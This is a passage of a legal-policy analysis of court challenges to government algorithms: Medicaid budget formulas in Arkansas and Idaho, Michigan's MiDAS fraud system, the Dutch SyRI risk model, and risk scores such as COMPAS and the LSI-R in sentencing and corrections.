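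An agency loses on procedure when a court objects to how it adopted the software, for example because it gave the public too little notice. It can then complete the missing step and readopt the same tool. An agency loses on substance when the court objects to the software itself or its effect on people, and it must then change the tool or give it up. Arkansas lost on procedure, while Idaho and the Netherlands lost largely on substance. In Michigan, the main dispute was whether the state could owe damages to people its software had accused of fraud.

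### Arkansas: the same formula, readopted

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people wash and dress at home. Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state merged two home-care programmes into one, ARChoices, and began allocating hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, which grouped people by their answers to questions about their needs. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, said most recipients now got about five hours of care a day instead of eight, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

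Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the formula had reduced their care by an average of 43%. A county court temporarily barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from reassessing them or cutting their hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the order that November (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). The judges decided only that the recipients were likely to win, so the formula still applied to everyone else in the programme.

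In his final ruling on 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen held that the Arkansas Department of Human Services had not described the nature and significance of the change in its public notice, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*. He barred the department from using the formula for anyone in the state until it had properly adopted a rule allowing it. Because the ruling was based on the notice, the department did not have to show that the formula was accurate or that the hours were enough.

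Within days, the department tried to fix the defect by adopting an emergency rule. Arkansas law lets an agency skip public notice if there is an "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, or if it must comply with federal law. The department argued that Griffen's order had created the emergency, because it could no longer assess anyone. A panel of state legislators accepted this argument and approved the rule.

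Griffen blocked the emergency rule a week after his first decision. He found that the rule probably did not meet the legal requirements for an emergency and that, without the block, recipients would lose hours before they could comment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). He then held the department in contempt of court, Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

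De Liban argued that there was no emergency because nurses could go back to deciding. But the federal Medicaid agency had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, and it told Arkansas that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The two older programmes had also expired. In little more than two years, the state had come to depend on the formula, partly because of the terms of its federal approval.

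The department next adopted a permanent rule, this time with public comments and five hearings. Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October 2018, 21 weeks after imposing it. By then almost 2,400 people were waiting for a decision on their applications, and more than 2,800 were overdue for their annual assessment.

In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Justice Shawn Womack wrote that Griffen had told the department to adopt a proper rule and that the emergency rule was one. Chief Justice Dan Kemp, dissenting, thought the department had got around the order "by running to the legislature". He noted that the department had not shown it had asked the federal agency about other methods.

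The dissent is more convincing on the facts, because an agency that fails to consult the public can always claim an emergency once a court stops it. The case only partly meets the test for accommodation. Legislators and judges tolerated a shortcut because the state depended on the formula, but the statute stayed the same and the department eventually complied with it.

The readopted formula lasted only about three months. In January 2019 the department switched to a different method, which the legislators' panel had approved in December. By April about 30 people had told Legal Aid that the new assessment had removed them from the programme. Some were rated not disabled enough to qualify, and others too disabled for home care. The lawsuit won recipients a public consultation and a delay, but it did not return decisions to the nurses' judgment.

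### Idaho: a formula built on bad data

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live in their own homes instead of institutions. About 3,600 people took part in 2016. An assessor visited each of them every year and recorded their needs on a form. Software turned the answers into a budget, and the services a person chose had to fit within it.

The software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments. A difference of a few points in an assessor's scores could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

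Participants sued in January 2012 after Idaho cut their budgets. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare at first refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret. The court stopped the cuts, and a federal appeals court upheld that order in 2015.

Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho ruled on the software itself in the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The department had built the formula from records of participants' needs and spending in 2009 and 2010, but had to discard most of those records.

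| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Records the department started with | 3,512 |
| After it discarded plainly wrong records | About 2,200 |
| After it removed records with unmatched Medicaid numbers | About 1,570 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

One of the discarded records listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The department kept about 21% of the records it started with. Winmill put the unused share at 66%, which appears to exclude the records discarded in the first step.

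The department replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. But a large enough sample can still be unrepresentative, and the department's own analyst had found that it included too few records from one region of the state. Winmill added that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and a lack of quality control.

The department also pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget. Winmill answered that hundreds of budgets could be too low even if the average was adequate. Department staff estimated that the formula gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. When the department still allowed human review of the software's figures, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they examined. People with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask for a review, so the 62% can't be applied to the whole programme.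 The staff estimates are also uncertain, because the department had never checked how many budgets were too low. A manager testified that the department's lawyers had advised it to stop testing the formula during the lawsuit.

Winmill had to decide whether the department had given participants due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires before a government takes someone's property. The appeals court had already ruled that their benefits were property. Winmill weighed the importance of the benefits to participants and the risk of error against the cost of further safeguards. Some errors were inevitable, so participants' ability to get them corrected mattered a great deal.

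Participants had little chance of successfully challenging their budgets. The department could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety", which no regulation defined, and it did not explain its refusals. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the department paid nobody specifically to help with appeals. Participants also could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at a hearing, because its publisher wanted to protect its copyright and keep the questions confidential.

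Some of these failures were procedural, and the department could have fixed them while keeping the formula. Winmill ordered it to define "health and safety", give reasons, find each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut, and let people use the booklet in appeals. But he also held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. More notice could not fix that, so the department had to improve the formula and test it regularly.

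### Ten years without a replacement in Idaho

The parties settled, and Winmill approved their agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new budget tool, which it aimed to finish by 2019. It missed that date and a later one in January 2020, and the court then set a deadline of June 2022. Until the new tool was ready, participants could keep their budget from the previous system if it was higher. This protected people from many of the formula's errors, but also made the delay easier to tolerate.

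The department chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale. In 2021 the participants' lawyers asked to see its manual, and the publisher refused to let the department share it. A judge ruled in August 2023 that keeping the manual from participants "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho reported. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to look for another tool.

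The department had already missed the 2022 deadline for a different reason. Idaho had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic, and the department said the federal Medicaid agency required it to run the old and new tools side by side until the conditions on that money expired in March 2024. The department decided to wait until then, and did not ask the court for more time or look for money to run both tools.

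In *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill, of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, held the department in contempt for this decision, though he called the question close. He accepted that the trouble over the manual had been unforeseen. That was generous, since his own 2016 ruling had dealt with a publisher's attempt to keep the previous scoring booklet out of hearings. But lawyers for the participants had also sat on the working group that compared the candidates, and apparently nobody there asked about the manual.

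Winmill imposed a mild penalty, requiring the department to pay the participants' lawyers for one year of monitoring. The participants had also asked him to order the department to base budgets on the services that officials approved for each person, and to use the old formula only for people who chose it. He refused because the change would need approval from the legislature and the federal agency and would delay the new tool. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

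The court appointed a special master, an outside expert who reports to the judge, in November 2024 to help choose a tool. Idaho Medicaid was still holding public meetings about the choice in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), a budget paper from January, describes the department as "back to square one" and proposes to withdraw funding that legislators approved in 2022 for improved services under the settlement.

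Arkansas lost on procedural grounds and could lawfully have kept its formula, but it replaced the formula within eight months. Idaho was still using its formula nine years after losing on substantive grounds, even though it had to replace it. The grounds for a ruling determine what an agency may do, but they do not reliably predict how long the software stays in use. In Idaho, nobody had an acceptable substitute ready, and each attempt to find one required the cooperation of a publisher, a federal agency or both.

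### Michigan: damages for automated accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud among people who had received unemployment benefits. According to a lawsuit over the system, MiDAS started an automated process that could end with the agency imposing penalties and seizing wages and tax refunds without meaningful notice or a hearing.

Grant Bauserman collected benefits between September 2013 and March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible, had misled it, and owed $19,910. He protested through its website, but in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. That September it reviewed the information he had sent and found that he had done nothing wrong. It later returned the money. By one estimate, the system's failures affected as many as 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims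 of jobless benefits system failure can seek damages* (2022).

Bauserman, Teddy Broe and Karl Williams sued for damages under the due-process clause of Michigan's constitution. The agency first argued that they had sued too late, and an appeals court agreed in 2017. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month limit ran from the day the state first took a person's property. Bauserman and Broe had met that deadline, but Williams had not. The starting date matters when software sends the accusations, because someone who never sees the notice may learn of the problem only when the state takes their money. Broe told the agency that he had not received its earlier messages.

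The harder question was whether the state had to pay damages at all. Nothing in the due-process clause mentions money, and the Supreme Court had never specifically held that people could claim it for a breach of the constitution. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven judges held that they could, with two exceptions:

- The constitution has given another branch of government the job of enforcing the right.
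- Another branch has already provided a remedy that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would.

The agency argued that the second exception applied because the state's unemployment law already let people appeal. Justice Megan Cavanagh, writing for the majority, rejected this argument. An appeal could settle whether someone qualified for benefits, but Bauserman's complaint was that the agency had taken his property without first giving him a fair chance to respond, and getting the money back did not resolve that complaint.

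Justice David Viviano, dissenting, argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages, and that the majority would consider a legislative remedy adequate only if it matched what the judges would have chosen. He also thought that Bauserman would have lost under the multi-factor test that Michigan's lower courts had been using. The US Supreme Court had taken a position closer to Viviano's a few weeks earlier. It "all but eliminated" comparable claims under the federal constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022), so another state might have owed no damages for using the same software.

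*Bauserman* made the law stricter in response to an automated system instead of accommodating it. Michigan's constitution had guaranteed due process long before MiDAS, but the court increased the penalty for violating that guarantee after the system had harmed people. The court also applied the new rule to events from years earlier, whereas the Massachusetts judges in *Eaton* had limited theirs almost entirely to future foreclosures. Applying the *Eaton* rule to past foreclosures could have taken houses from people who had bought them in good faith, while damages in *Bauserman* would cost Michigan money.

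The ruling is a limited precedent for automated systems. The court allowed the claims to proceed and sent the case back to a lower court without finding that MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. The ruling also applies to any breach by state officials that the two exceptions don't exclude, whether or not the officials used software.

In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) expects existing law of this general kind to govern most disputes about government algorithms, because legislators will struggle to define automation and disagree about whether it does more good than harm. *Bauserman* supports that prediction. But Engstrom also warns that individual challenges to benefit decisions rarely fix the system behind them, and that scholars rely too much on a few disasters such as MiDAS. Idaho has not yet replaced its formula, even after a successful lawsuit on behalf of every participant.

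### SyRI: a secret risk model

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for benefit and tax fraud. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies could ask the social affairs minister to combine their files on the people in an area. The files could cover subjects such as work, taxes, housing, property and past fines. An official body replaced names with codes, and analysts compared the data with a set of risk indicators. If the result suggested fraud, the minister could send the agencies a risk report marking the person as worth investigating.

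Agencies were comparing personal data to detect welfare fraud years before SyRI had its own legal basis. They agreed to work together on fraud in 2003, and in 2005 they began a project that compared welfare recipients' water use with their declared living situation in 65 municipalities, which the data protection authority criticised. Between 2008 and 2014 the agencies used SyRI or its precursors in 22 investigations, most of them aimed at particular neighbourhoods. Parliament gave SyRI its own legal basis from January 2014, without meaningful debate and after nearly a decade of pilots that had no such basis, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*.

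The 2014 law looks like an accommodation because it authorised what agencies were already doing, although some rules on linking files had existed since 2004. But there is little sign that Parliament passed the law because SyRI would have been hard to remove. Agencies had used SyRI in only a small share of the 160 joint investigations of those years, so they could evidently work without it.

Civil rights groups, two individuals and the trade union federation FNV challenged the law under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as the country's economic wellbeing, and is necessary in a democratic society. The Hague District Court decided the case on the last requirement (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*,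 2020).

The judges first agreed with the government that there was a pressing social need for the law. Nobody disputed the government's figures, which included €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The challengers objected that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the judges did not require the government to prove in advance that the system worked.

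They then asked whether the law struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. In the government's favor, the law listed the types of data and the agencies that could take part, imposed confidentiality, and required deletion within two years. But the risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project were secret. The government announced each project in its gazette but did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a risk report about them. The judges considered such a report serious even if no investigation followed, because the minister could keep it for two years and pass it to the police or prosecutors on request.

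The judges declared that the law had no binding effect because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It gave no information about which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk, so neither the person concerned nor anyone else could check whether the system had used those facts properly. The judges did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

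The agencies lost on substance, so they could not revive SyRI by repeating the steps that had led to the 2014 law. But the judges accepted the law's aim and the idea of linking files to pursue it, and rejected the law only "in its current form". Parliament could try again with better safeguards.

### The Dutch law on data-sharing partnerships

The government sent Parliament a bill on data-sharing partnerships on 24 April 2020, eleven weeks after the judgment, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's publication service. The government had started work on the bill before the judgment, although the timing suggests a replacement for SyRI. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had reviewed a first version in 2019. The Senate passed the bill in June 2024, and it took effect on 1 March 2025.

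The Act covers four partnerships that already existed, which deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets, and people with complex problems involving both crime and care, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). As with SyRI, Parliament was writing detailed rules for cooperation that agencies had already begun. FNV and the National Client Council, which represents benefit recipients, had both challenged SyRI in court. They opposed this bill too because they feared another scandal like the one in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that the data protection authority objected to several drafts.

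The new law is narrower than SyRI in an important respect. Only one partnership, iCOV, which looks for criminal and unexplained wealth, may analyse data automatically, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerp van een algemene maatregel* (2024), the justice ministry's response to the Council of State. The Act therefore gives one form of automated analysis a firmer legal basis but does not bring back general searches for benefit fraud in particular neighbourhoods.

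It also adds safeguards that SyRI lacked. People are notified when the partners exchange their data, Computable reported, and the rules provide for audits. A committee must review whether new kinds of data processing are lawful, and managers who reject its advice must give reasons. But the committee's members come from the participating organisations. The Council of State suggested an outside chair to make it more independent, and the minister declined to require one, partly because few outsiders would have the necessary expertise.

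The Act is looser than the SyRI law in one respect, because partners can generally keep data for up to five years instead of two. The notifications are an improvement, but they may not satisfy the reasoning in the SyRI judgment. A person who learns that agencies have shared their data still does not know which facts the analysis counts against them, and the judges had objected to that lack of information.

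## Risk scores in criminal sentencing

The Hague court rejected SyRI in 2020 largely because nobody outside the government could check how its secret model assessed people. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had heard a similar objection in *Loomis* in 2016, about COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a secret formula to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judges allowed COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided written warnings accompanied them.

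### How COMPAS turns a record into a score

Northpointe, now called equivant, designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help prison and probation officials place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, according to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It compares this information with data on other offenders and produces three scores from one to ten, for pretrial risk, the risk of reoffending in general and the risk of violent reoffending. A separate part of the assessment covers needs such as housing, work and help with drug use.

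Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, gives a simple example of how such tools work. If police later rearrested 60 of 100 people who shared a defendant's characteristics, a tool could put that defendant's risk at 60%. The figure describes the group, so a person can score high for something they have never done. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections warned its staff that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision would score medium or high for risk of violence even with no violent offences.

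The table shows how much of this Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, could examine.

| Part of the assessment | What Loomis could see |
|---|---|
| Answers about his criminal history | A list of 21 questions and answers |
| His three scores | A bar chart, the same one the judge had |
| The weight of each answer | Nothing |
| The people the program compared him with | Almost nothing; the court later described them as a national sample |
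| How the program used his sex | Nothing definite; the two sides disagreed about it |

The list may have covered only a small part of what the program considered. Pruss says COMPAS compares 137 factors, including demographic details but not race.

### The sentencing rules under strain

American defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional for a judge to impose the death penalty partly because of a report that the defence lawyers had not seen. A Wisconsin appeals court applied the same reasoning to lesser penalties in *State v. Skaff* (1989). It held that defendants must be able to read the presentence report, an official account of their record and circumstances, because they are best placed to correct it. A secret formula strains this rule because it produces information about defendants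 that they cannot check.

Wisconsin judges must also fit the sentence to the individual, which is hard to reconcile with using a prediction about a group. They may not base a sentence on race or sex. COMPAS took sex into account. It had no question about race, but critics of risk tools argued that other factors, such as family background and education, could raise the risk scores of minority defendants.

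### The sentence in *Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to be used to decide whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence should be.

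The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge, Scott Horne, that the scores were relevant to the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and that judges did not know which population it compared a defendant with. Horne replied that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Loomis's lawyer later conceded that the defence would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. The appeal was therefore about whether a judge could consider such a score at all.

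### Three arguments and the court's answers

Loomis argued that the secret formula prevented him from checking the accuracy of his scores. The judges replied that he could verify the 21 answers, had the same report as Horne, and could offer other evidence that the scores were wrong. They distinguished *Gardner* and *Skaff* because officials in those cases had withheld the report itself.

This answer covers mistakes in the data but not in the formula. For example, the list recorded 12 previous arrests. If the program gave too much weight to arrests, Loomis's score could be wrong even if every answer he could check was correct.

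Outsiders can test a secret formula without seeing it by comparing past scores with what people went on to do. The judges cited several such studies, whose results were mixed. A New York study found that the general score predicted reoffending satisfactorily. Reviewers in California found no sound evidence in 2007 that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, but a later California study found that the general score met the conventional standard and the violence score did not. Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson also cited a study in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. If that holds generally, courts could have gotten similar predictions from a formula that any defendant could read.

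Loomis's second argument was that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The judges agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the outcome. But they reasoned that a score considered alongside other evidence gives a judge more information, and so helps fit the sentence to the person. The Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with a computed score in about 10% of cases, and the judges expected courts to use similar discretion.

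Loomis's third argument was that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said it compared men with men and women with women. The judges did not need to decide which description was correct. Men reoffend more often than women on average, so the judges thought a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both groups. They also found no proof that Horne had relied on Loomis's sex.

An obvious weakness in that reasoning is that accuracy on average does not always justify treating the sexes differently. Loomis had pointed to *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although the state had statistics to support the difference. But *Craig* applied the constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and Loomis had relied only on due process, so the ruling in his case leaves the equal-protection question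 open.

### Limits and written cautions

All seven justices rejected the appeal, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reported. They also restricted how judges could use the scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Within those limits, judges may use scores to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether supervision would be safe, and set its conditions.

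Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and should also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risks;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
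- the tool's developers intended it for corrections officials, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply together. Deciding whether someone can live safely in the community is often the same as deciding whether to send them to prison. Horne had cited the risk assessment as a reason to rule out probation, which looks like one of the forbidden uses. The justices avoided the problem by accepting his later explanation and finding that he had given the score "little or no weight".

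In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. An appeals court would struggle to tell the two apart, because a judge who relied on a score would still have to list other reasons. Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe even though the lawyers at the hearing could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked.

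The cautions require much less of the state than a ban would, or a rule that it must validate a tool before using it. A judge who learns that the scores may be unfair to minorities still does not know whether a particular defendant's score of eight should be a six. In *Loomis*, the presentence report already included a caution about what the scores were not for, but both Judge Horne and the prosecutor cited them anyway. The court responded by requiring more cautions, although this one had not worked as intended. One hearing cannot show how judges generally respond to warnings, and Horne maintained that the scores had made no difference.

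### The dispute over racial bias

The caution about minority offenders reflected a dispute that had begun seven weeks before the judgment. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that the program was more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

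Both statements can be true of the same tool. Suppose it rates 100 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, reoffended | 40 (67%) | 20 (67%) |
| Rated low risk | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, reoffended | 8 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high | 20 of 52 (38%) | 10 of 66 (15%) |
| Share of reoffenders wrongly rated low | 8 of 48 (17%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |

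A high rating means the same in both groups, as Northpointe said of its scores. Yet a person in group A who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high rating as a similar person in group B. This happens because more people in group A reoffended overall (48 against 34). Computer scientists have since proposed many definitions of fairness, and choosing between them means deciding which errors matter most. Under the Wisconsin caution, each judge had to make that choice without being given the figures.

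### Indiana and Kansas

Indiana approved risk scores six years before Wisconsin did. Anthony Malenchik was sentenced there to six years, with two suspended, for receiving stolen property as a habitual offender. His presentence report included a high-risk score of 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). An official fills in this form partly from records and partly by judging things such as how much a person's family relationships could improve, so the score depends somewhat on who fills it in.

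In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court said that a score may inform how a person serves a sentence, including whether to suspend part of it and what treatment to order, but not the sentence's overall length. The Wisconsin judges later cited this distinction. According to its manual, the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

In other respects the Indiana judges were more enthusiastic than Wisconsin's. They encouraged trial courts to use the scores and required no warnings. They also disapproved of a 2008 appeals court opinion, *Rhodes v. State*, which had said that scoring models undercut a judge's duty to set an individual sentence. Malenchik objected that defence lawyers did not get the scoring sheets before the hearing. The judges thought it was enough that he could see the results in the presentence report and present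 evidence against them. According to a summary by the Indiana Office of Court Services (2010), they confirmed in a companion case, *J.S. v. State*, that a trial judge could also disregard a score.

A Kansas court took the question of disclosure more seriously in 2017. John Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the state's guidelines called for probation. He scored as high-risk on the LSI-R, so the judge could place him under community corrections instead of the ordinary court probation service. Walls thought the rating was wrong because he had no record of violence and no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer asked for the completed assessment but got only the cover page, which listed total scores for general topics.

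In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence and ordered the trial court to let him see the questions in his risk assessment, his answers and the score for each item. State law entitled the defence to the presentence report, which included the assessment. The court also found that Walls had been denied due process. The trial judge had been required to rely on the score, because Kansas law allowed community corrections only for people whom the assessment rated at least a moderate risk.

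This last point explains much of the difference between the Kansas and Wisconsin cases. Horne could say that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, but the Kansas judge could not have made the same order without the LSI-R. When a statute gives a score legal effect, courts can no longer give the usual answer that the score is only one factor among many.

Loomis would also have learned more from item scores than from his bar chart, because item scores show how much each answer contributed. But *Walls* has limited reach. The judges marked the opinion not for publication, and the case concerned who would supervise a person on probation. The order also excluded proprietary material, which Walls had not requested. A company that treats its scoring as a trade secret could argue that this exclusion covers it.

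### *Ewert v. Canada*: a duty to test the tools

Canada's highest court considered risk tools that prisons use after sentencing. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada had used scores from psychological and statistical tools to help decide his security level and whether to recommend parole or allow escorted absences. Ewert challenged five of the tools, which had been developed and tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. He argued that no research confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

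A 1992 Canadian statute requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the government argued that this meant keeping accurate records of test scores. Two of the Supreme Court's nine judges agreed, but the majority held that the duty also covered the accuracy of the scores themselves. The service had known since 2000 of concerns about the tools that produced the scores, but had done no research on whether they were valid for Indigenous prisoners. It had tested other tools for the same problem and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, so it had little basis for claiming that research was impossible.

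The burden of proof decided the case. An appeals court had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court said he only had to show that the service had reason to doubt the tools and had failed to check them. Ewert's own expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought cultural bias was likely but could not say whether its effect was tolerable or profound, and only the service could find out. An English defendant who disputes a computer's output, by contrast, must first find evidence of a fault.

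Ewert's constitutional claims failed for the same lack of evidence. Without proof that the tools overestimated the risk from Indigenous prisoners, he could not show that using them was discriminatory or arbitrary. The trial judge had intended to bar the tools for Indigenous prisoners until a study confirmed their reliability. The Supreme Court granted a more modest remedy, a declaration that the service had broken the law. The service had to research the tools if it wished to keep using them, and might have to stop depending on the results.

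Researchers have since tested some other tools. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2024) found that the scale, which helps to set a prisoner's first security level, still had predictive validity for Indigenous men. That finding is only partly reassuring, because a scale can correctly rank Indigenous men from lower to higher risk and still rate all of them too high. *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (2026) addresses this kind of problem in two tools used in Quebec's correctional system by examining whether individual questions work differently for Indigenous and non-Indigenous men.

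### What officials do with the scores

The *Loomis* cautions rely on judges to give a score the right weight once they know its weaknesses. One reason to doubt that they will is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the same advice from a person. Pruss considers this bias a plausible danger in overloaded criminal courts.

Early research on bail in Kentucky, cited by Pruss, suggests that judges were more likely to override a low risk score and set harsher bond conditions when the defendant was Black (Stevenson 2018; Albright 2019). If so, judges could still treat two similar defendants with the same score unequally, by accepting the score for one and rejecting it for the other. These decisions were about release before trial, however, and judges may treat scores differently at sentencing.

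More recent evidence comes from child welfare. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers decided whether to intervene in a family. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm relied too much on past records or lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decision. They did not object to the tool on principle.

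Caseworkers who discuss a case with colleagues may be less swayed by a score than a judge who sits alone with a long list of hearings. But if judges also react mainly to extreme scores, warnings would matter most for defendants like Loomis, who scored high on all three scales. The caseworkers' criticisms also resemble some of the *Loomis* cautions, and apparently came from their own experience. Judges who see many scores might come to similar views on their own, in which case a written notice would add little.

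### Whether the tools change how judges think about punishment

Most critics of risk scores worry about accuracy and bias. Pruss argues that even an accurate, unbiased tool would affect how judges understand their task, and calls this effect domain distortion.

Legal formalism is the theory that a judge can derive a single correct answer from the rules and the facts. Many legal scholars reject it because judges also have to interpret the law as circumstances change. An algorithm cannot do this, since it gives the same output whenever it receives the same data. Pruss therefore argues that using an algorithm to make sentences more consistent assumes that sentencing has correct answers that a mechanical procedure can find.

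Risk scores also raise a question about the purpose of punishment. Courts traditionally decide guilt separately from the sentence, but a risk score brings a prediction about future guilt into the sentence for a present crime. The score may also use facts for which a defendant deserves no blame, such as education and family relationships. This makes sense if punishment exists to prevent crime, but not if it exists to give people what they deserve. Pruss contrasts the tools with the US federal sentencing guidelines, which were also meant to limit judges' discretion. The guidelines' drafters let criminal history affect a sentence but excluded characteristics such as age and race, even where these predicted reoffending.

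The argument about formalism seems weaker in these cases. COMPAS and the LSI-R estimate risk but do not prescribe a sentence, and Indiana's judges may ignore the score. Pruss accepts that the effect depends on how much a score influences the decision. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, reads *Loomis* as an attempt to leave sentencing to the judge's moral judgment, informed by statistics, but he doubts this compromise will last if judges defer to machines.

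The argument about purpose is harder to dismiss. Judges considered the risk of reoffending long before they had software, as Pruss acknowledges, and Wisconsin law already required them to weigh public protection together with the gravity of the offence and the defendant's character. But of these considerations, only the risk to the public is now scored from one to ten. The *Loomis* court recognized part of this problem when it called risk tools "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because sentences also serve retribution and deterrence.

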